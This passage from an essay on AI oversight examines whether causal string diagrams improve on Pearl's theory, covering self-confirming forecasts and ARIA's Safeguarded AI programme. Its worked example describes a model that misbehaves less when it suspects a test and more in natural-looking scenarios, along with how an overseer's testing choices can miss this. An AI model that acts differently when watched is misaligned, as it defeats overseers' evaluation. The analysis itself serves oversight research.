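Exact inference over unknown activations is impractical. Each activation in one layer can depend on all 4,096 in the layer before, so elimination needs a table with at least 4,097 variables. Even if each activation could only be on or off, the table would have about 10¹²³³ entries. We don't need this table when we know the input, because the input fixes every activation.

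If the whole text is on record, Ravfogel and colleagues' method infers the sampler's noise separately for each token, which takes only about one forward pass plus some random draws that add little compute. But if the log is missing 100 tokens of reasoning from the middle of a run, and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible texts for the gap. We could generate many candidates and weight each by how probable it makes the text that follows. This works if many candidates fit reasonably well, but if only a few rare ones do, we may never generate them.

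Searching for the components behind a behaviour can be expensive even though each test is cheap. The model has 32 × 32 = 1,024 attention heads. The table shows how long it would take to test every set of a given size on one text of 1,000 tokens:

| Heads changed together | Number of sets | Time at 0.16 seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 3 minutes |
| 2 | 523,776 | 23 hours |
| 3 | 178 million | 11 months |
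| 10 | 3 × 10²³ | 10¹⁵ years |

A thousand processors would cut the time for sets of three to about eight hours but would make no practical difference for sets of ten. An overseer could instead test heads one at a time and keep only those that matter. This misses pairs of heads that do the same job, since switching off either one alone changes nothing.

### Models that make themselves true

In the discussion so far, the overseer's model has had no effect on the system it describes. In *Causality and deceit*, Pavlovic and Pavlovic (2019) study what happens when it does. Their examples include the placebo effect and early Facebook, which attracted members by convincing them that many of their friends had already joined. An overseer's forecasts could similarly affect an AI system if they end up in its training data.

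Suppose, with invented numbers, that an overseer forecasts a misbehaviour rate r, the AI partly imitates the forecast, and the actual rate is 0.1 + 0.5r. A forecast of 60% leads to a rate of 40%. The overseer corrects the forecast to 40% and finds a rate of 30%, then corrects it to 30% and finds 25%. The forecasts approach 20%, the one forecast that produces a matching rate, so every later test would confirm it. But if the overseer had forecast zero, the rate would have been only 10%.

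Pavlovic and Pavlovic prove that such self-confirming models always exist under three axioms:

1. Every causal model describes exactly one process, up to differences nobody can observe.
2. Every process has a model whose predictions match everything we can observe of it.
3. If a process has an adjustable setting, then changing the setting in the model gives a model of the changed process.

In the string diagrams, one type of wire carries causal models. A process q takes the overseer's model as one of its inputs. The proof gives a model Γ that correctly predicts how q behaves when given Γ.

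1. Some models describe processes that themselves take a model as input. The axioms provide a box Ξ that takes such a model M and another model M′, and returns a model of what M's process does when given M′.
2. Build a process that takes a model M, copies it, forms Ξ(M, M) and feeds the result to q.
3. By the second axiom, this process has a model. Call it G.
4. Let Γ = Ξ(G, G).

Feeding Γ to q runs the process from step 2 on G. G models that process, and Γ models what the process does when given G, so the result matches Γ's predictions. One step in the diagram replaces two copies of G with a single G and a copying dot, which is allowed because G is a definite model with no randomness.

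Kleene's recursion theorem implies that a program can be written to use its own text, and its proof rests on a similar argument. Ackerman and colleagues use the theorem to show that if a program is meant to condition arbitrary distributions, then for every distribution and observation, some description of the distribution makes the program return nothing informative.

The second axiom is a strong assumption because it requires the modelling language to cover processes that read models written in the same language, much as programs can read other programs. Self-confirming models can also be useless. Suppose a process samples one of two outcomes from the model's prediction and then produces the other. A self-confirming model of this process must either give both outcomes the same probability or make no prediction at all, which the framework also allows. The theorem also doesn't show how likely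 an overseer is to end up with a self-confirming model.

Pavlovic and Pavlovic suggest that all causal cognition, human or artificial, is subjective whenever models affect what they describe. That seems too strong. In the forecasting example, 20% is a correct prediction of what happens when the overseer forecasts 20%, but it would be a mistake to treat it as the rate under every forecast. The overseer can learn the rates under other forecasts by intervening on the forecast, for instance by giving different forecasts to separate copies of the AI.

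The danger is greater when the overseer's model also determines which tests to run, because the second axiom only requires the model to match what the overseer observes. Suppose an overseer believes the AI in the test example misbehaves only in artificial-looking scenarios, and therefore checks only those. The overseer finds misbehaviour in 24% of them and has no record of any elsewhere, as the model predicts. Yet the AI also misbehaves in 17% of natural-looking scenarios. More tests of the same kind would never reveal this, but 20 random checks of natural-looking runs would have about a 98% chance of finding at least one case.

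## Whether the diagrams add anything to Pearl's theory

An overseer could have worked out nearly every number in the test example with a causal graph, a table of probabilities and ordinary algebra. A sceptic might therefore argue that string diagrams only restate Pearl's theory:

1. For finite probabilities, the diagrams define the same quantities as Pearl's theory.
2. The diagrammatic procedures for identifying a query translate existing procedures.
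3. Overseers work with finite systems, or with systems they approximate numerically.
4. So the diagrams settle no oversight question that was open before.

Lorenz and Tull would accept much of this, since they describe their own work on causal models as a reformulation.

### The same quantities, and fewer of them

The claim about quantities is correct. When the boxes contain stochastic matrices, cutting out a box gives Pearl's truncated factorisation, and the parallel-worlds diagram gives the same answer as abduction, intervention and prediction. The diagram gives zero where Pearl's formula would be undefined, but this is only a difference in labelling.

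If anything, the conventional theory covers more. Suppose an overseer asks how often the model would misbehave in artificial-looking scenarios if it were only as suspicious as it is in natural-looking ones. This is a nested counterfactual, because we first find the value T would have had with K=0, and then use it in a world where K=1. In the test example, the answer is 0.2 × 0.15 + 0.8 × 0.60 = 51%, compared with the 24% that the overseer sees in the logs for artificial-looking scenarios. The logged rate therefore understates how strong the temptations are.

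Lorenz and Tull's definition doesn't include this query, because their worlds share only noise, whereas this query needs a value of T to pass from one world to another. The extra wire would be easy to draw, but they leave nested counterfactuals to future work. The conventional theory has had a complete identification algorithm for them since 2021. It also has an extensive literature on causal loops, such as feedback between two variables, which Lorenz and Tull's models exclude.

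### The same procedures, with one discovery

Lorenz and Tull say that id-cf, their procedure for counterfactuals, and its criteria "only translate" Shpitser and Pearl's results into diagrams. For interventions, the comb method handles a case that Tian and Pearl had already solved, and the complete test for the general case still has no diagrammatic version.

Lorenz and Tull also reject Jacobs, Kissinger and Zanasi's claim that their surgery theorem, the result behind the comb method, is more general than Tian and Pearl's. Lorenz and Tull later found that Englberger and Dhami's definition of abstraction needed a repair. People who work with diagrams can evidently still misjudge what a theorem covers, though in both cases others in the field made the correction.

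The translation did reveal something new, the condition missing from some published formulas. In the safety-warning example, this condition is P(refusal | do(no warning)) > 0 in Pearl's notation, so the conventional theory could already express it. Lorenz and Tull noticed the omission because of a normalisation box they couldn't erase.

The claim about procedures therefore still holds, but the sceptic's conclusion needs a small correction, because the diagrams exposed a mistake in an answer people had considered settled.

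### Proofs for several kinds of process

An overseer's logs are finite, and computers store activations with finitely many digits, so the claim about finite systems also holds for most oversight queries. The best reason to look beyond finite probabilities is that one diagrammatic proof can cover several kinds of process.

Lorenz and Tull distinguish three results of trying to identify a causal effect:

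- They find a formula using only the general rules for diagrams. The formula then holds for every kind of process that obeys those rules.
- They find a formula that also depends on the particular data, for example on a number being positive.
- They find no formula. To show that none exists, they need two models that fit the same data but disagree about the effect, and whether such models exist depends on the kind of process.

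Positive results therefore carry over more easily than negative ones. In the test example, cutting the wire for Y shows that the monitor's flag is independent of K and T given Y. The same cut also shows that if the monitor can miss misbehaviour at all, it can miss it in every kind of scenario where misbehaviour is possible.

A sceptic can fairly reply that the general proof establishes no new fact here. We can get the same result by giving each possible outcome some positive probability, applying the ordinary theorem, and then looking at which outcomes have positive probability. This works because sums and products of positive numbers are always positive. The general proof does save us these steps.

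A more impressive example is the Aldous–Hoover theorem, which concerns infinite tables of random values. Suppose each row is a scenario, each column is a model, and each entry is a misbehaviour score. If the order of the rows and columns doesn't matter, we can write each score as a function of four independent pieces of noise: one for the whole table, one for its row, one for its column and one for the entry itself. *The Aldous–Hoover Theorem in Categorical Probability* (2024) proves this with Markov categories, and one version of its proof finds the independences by cutting wires. The proof is new, but probabilists have known the result since around 1980. An overseer's table is finite, so the theorem applies to it only as an idealisation.

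The diagrams may add more when applied to neural networks. *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (2024) draws a decision tree, a neural network, a simplified transformer and a causal model in the same language. Pearl's theory takes the variables as given, whereas someone who wants to find T in a network has to relate two such drawings. Earlier definitions of causal abstraction already did this without category theory. Mechanism-level abstraction does seem new, but Lorenz and Tull leave its significance to future work.

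### What a notation can do without new quantities

Even if all three premises were true without exception, the conclusion wouldn't quite follow, because two notations can define the same quantities while one makes answers easier to find.

Quantum computing provides a good precedent. Engineers describe a quantum circuit by a matrix, and the ZX-calculus describes the same matrices with string diagrams. Yet Piedeleu and Zanasi report that the best current algorithms for simplifying quantum circuits use the ZX-calculus, and that many companies in the field are adopting it. The diagrams' rewrite rules helped people find shorter circuits that compute the same thing.

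Causal diagrams don't yet have a success of this kind. Jacobs and colleagues say they "briefly speculate" about practical advantages, such as computing channels in advance for common medical cases. In *Topos Causal Models*, Mahadevan (2025) takes a different categorical approach, in which an intervention creates a submodel of the original. Mahadevan says the paper is not meant to contribute an algorithm.

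Lorenz and Tull's main argument for diagrams is that they hold the graph and the probabilities in a single object. Conventional causal reasoning goes back and forth between the two. One checks the graph to see which calculation is allowed, does the calculation, and then perhaps alters the graph and checks again. The formula itself doesn't record any of this. In the test example, the effect of T on Y is

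Σ_k P(k) × P(Y | T, k)

Now suppose that K recorded whether the model remarks that the scenario looks artificial, and that T causes this remark. We could still calculate the formula, but the result would generally no longer be the effect of T, and we couldn't tell this from the formula alone. In a diagram, K's wire either enters the box for T or comes out of it (directly or through other boxes), so anyone following the calculation can see whether K affects T or T affects K. A careful person with a graph beside the formula would also see this, so the diagram only makes mistakes less likely.

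Diagrams also preserve distinctions that ordinary notation tends to hide, such as the one between copying a result and running a process again.

Lorenz and Tull ask why anyone needs an elegant notation when algorithms can already solve many causal problems. They reply that a good language helps a science progress, that people still reason through examples with pen and paper, and that causal reasoning should be easy enough to teach widely, perhaps even in schools. They support this with many worked examples. But they don't compare people who learned from diagrams with people who learned from graphs and formulas, so the claim that diagrams reduce mistakes is plausible but untested.

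As the sceptic says, a patient enough overseer could answer any finite query that the diagrams cover without using them. But the overseer might take longer, and might not notice when a formula yields no answer.

### One query in three notations

For the run in which the model suspected a test and behaved well, the overseer wants to know the probability that it would have misbehaved without that suspicion. In the test example, this probability lies between 0.448 and 0.598, depending on the noise.

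In the potential-outcome notation of Jerzy Neyman and Donald Rubin, which many statisticians use, every run has two outcomes. Y₁ is what the model does if it suspects a test, and Y₀ is what it does if it doesn't. We observe only Y₁ in suspicious runs and only Y₀ in the others. The query becomes

P(Y₀=1 | T=1, Y=0) = P(Y₀=1, Y₁=0 | T=1) / P(Y₁=0 | T=1)

The numerator involves both outcomes of the same run, so the overseer needs an added assumption to get a single answer. The monotone noise assumption becomes Y₁ ≤ Y₀ in every run, which again gives 0.448. To calculate this from the logs, the overseer must also assume that T is independent of the pair (Y₀, Y₁) given K.

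A probabilistic program is a program that makes random choices and can condition on observations. Here is one for the same query:

```
k  = flip(0.5)
t  = flip(0.8 if k = 1, otherwise 0.2)
u  = roll(20)
y  = 1 if u <= 20 * rate(t, k), otherwise 0
y0 = 1 if u <= 20 * rate(0, k), otherwise 0
observe t = 1 and y = 0
return y0
```

The function flip(p) returns 1 with probability p, roll(20) rolls a fair twenty-sided die, and rate looks up the misbehaviour rate in the example's table. The program returns 1 with probability 0.448. If the line for y0 rolled the die again instead of reusing u, the probability would be 0.513. Both programs run without an error and agree with every experiment. The programmer has to choose how the worlds share their noise but may do so without noticing, and the single number doesn't show that there is a range of possible answers.

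The string diagram for this query must show what the two worlds share and what the intervention replaces, but it can leave the function for Y unspecified. Simplifying the diagram leaves a noise wire that feeds both copies of this function, which is a sign that experiments may not determine the answer.

The drawing doesn't show whether the noise is monotone, independent or opposed, because the three cases have the same wiring and differ only in what is inside the boxes. Potential outcomes are clearer here, since monotonicity can be written as Y₁ ≤ Y₀.

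| | Potential outcomes | Probabilistic program | String diagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to express "without suspicion" | The subscript in Y₀ | A second calculation with t set to 0 | A fixed value in place of the box for T |
| How to express that K affects both T and Y | An assumption of independence given K | The use of k in both calculations | K's wire, which enters both boxes |
| How to express that the worlds share noise | An assumption about Y₀ and Y₁ together | The same variable u on two lines | One noise wire that splits |
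| If the noise is unknown | Derive a range or add an assumption | Pick some noise, or run several versions | Simplify the diagram, but leave it unevaluated |

Choosing between a program and a diagram is partly a choice of layout. *Probabilistic Programming with Exact Conditions* (2023) defines a simple programming language in which every valid change to a string diagram corresponds to a provable equality between programs, and vice versa. Mahadevan writes that categorical approaches also extend to potential outcomes.

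Translating between notations can lose information that a counterfactual needs. *A Complete Axiomatisation of Equivalence for Discrete Probabilistic Programming* (2024) gives equations for string diagrams that are enough to prove any two programs equal if they produce the same distribution. If a tool used such equations to simplify the program above before anyone added the line for y0, it could replace the die roll and the comparison with flip(rate(t, k)), which gives the same probabilities for y. But this would remove the variable u, which the line for y0 needs to reuse. An overseer should therefore build both worlds before simplifying.

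*String Diagrams with Factorized Densities* (Sennesh and van de Meent, 2023) addresses a related problem. Joining two channels removes the values on the wire between them, but programmers usually need these values because inference methods work with the joint distribution of all the random choices in a program. The paper therefore defines boxes with two parts, a distribution over recorded random values and a deterministic function that turns these values into outputs. Two boxes can have different parts and still give the same output probabilities, as the three noise models do. Sennesh and van de Meent show that causal models made from such boxes allow both interventional and counterfactual queries. They describe this as a step towards closing the gap between category theory and the way people write probabilistic programs.

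### Use in practice

There appears to be no published case of a safety team or evaluator changing a decision because of a string diagram. AISI's investigators replayed edited transcripts of Mythos 5 and counted attacks, and Google compared the model's reasoning with its solutions. Companies and evaluators may have used diagrams without publishing anything about it.

The most obvious place to look is Safeguarded AI, a programme of the British government-funded Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), a call for proposals, offered up to £3.5 million for 10 to 16 theory projects in their first year. String diagrams came first in its list of welcome themes. ARIA wanted a common language for describing the world, an AI system and the proof that the system is safe in that world. The language was meant to cover SCMs and large language models, among many other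 things, and to handle the internal structure of a neural network with 100 million parameters, which is small compared with today's language models.

This work is quite theoretical, judging by the descriptions of funded projects on ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page for researchers. Fabio Zanasi set out to find complete sets of equations for string diagrams of random processes. Pawel Sobocinski's team is combining Markov categories with a diagrammatic form of logic to create languages for safety requirements. Sam Staton's team is studying imprecise probability, which puts bounds on the chance of unsafe behaviour when nobody knows the exact distribution. By August 2026, seven of the 22 theory projects listed on ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page had closed, including Zanasi's, while Sobocinski's and Staton's were still active.

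The programme has changed direction. It stopped selecting a team for its machine-learning track, and in an interview ARIA (2025) described a broader plan for tools that check software and hardware as well as control systems. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the revised programme thesis of May 2026, explains that £18 million intended for machine learning went to these tools instead, partly because AI had progressed faster than expected. The thesis calls categorical and diagrammatic foundations "our bet" for a common modelling language, and its first applications are in cybersecurity. It cites a helicopter whose verified software withstood sustained attacks by testers, but that success came from an earlier American programme that used formal verification, not string diagrams. The ARIA programme runs until the end of 2027, so it is too early to call the bet a failure.

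Ammann also wants safety requirements to include counterfactual queries, such as a limit on the probability of harm "relative to a do-nothing counterfactual". Here a precise notation could affect a decision. Suppose an AI system controls part of a power grid, and a blackout has, to invent some numbers, a 2% chance if the system acts and a 3% chance if it does nothing. If the requirement compares the two rates, the system passes, because it lowers the risk by one percentage point. But the requirement might limit the chance that the system causes a blackout that would not have happened if it had done nothing. That chance could be anywhere from 0 to 2%, depending on how the two worlds share their noise. With a limit of 1%, nobody could tell from the two rates whether the system passes.

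The two readings have different string diagrams. The comparison of rates needs two separate diagrams, one for each policy, while the limit on blackouts caused by the system needs a single diagram in which both worlds share their noise. Potential-outcome notation would also show the ambiguity, because only the second reading refers to both outcomes at once.
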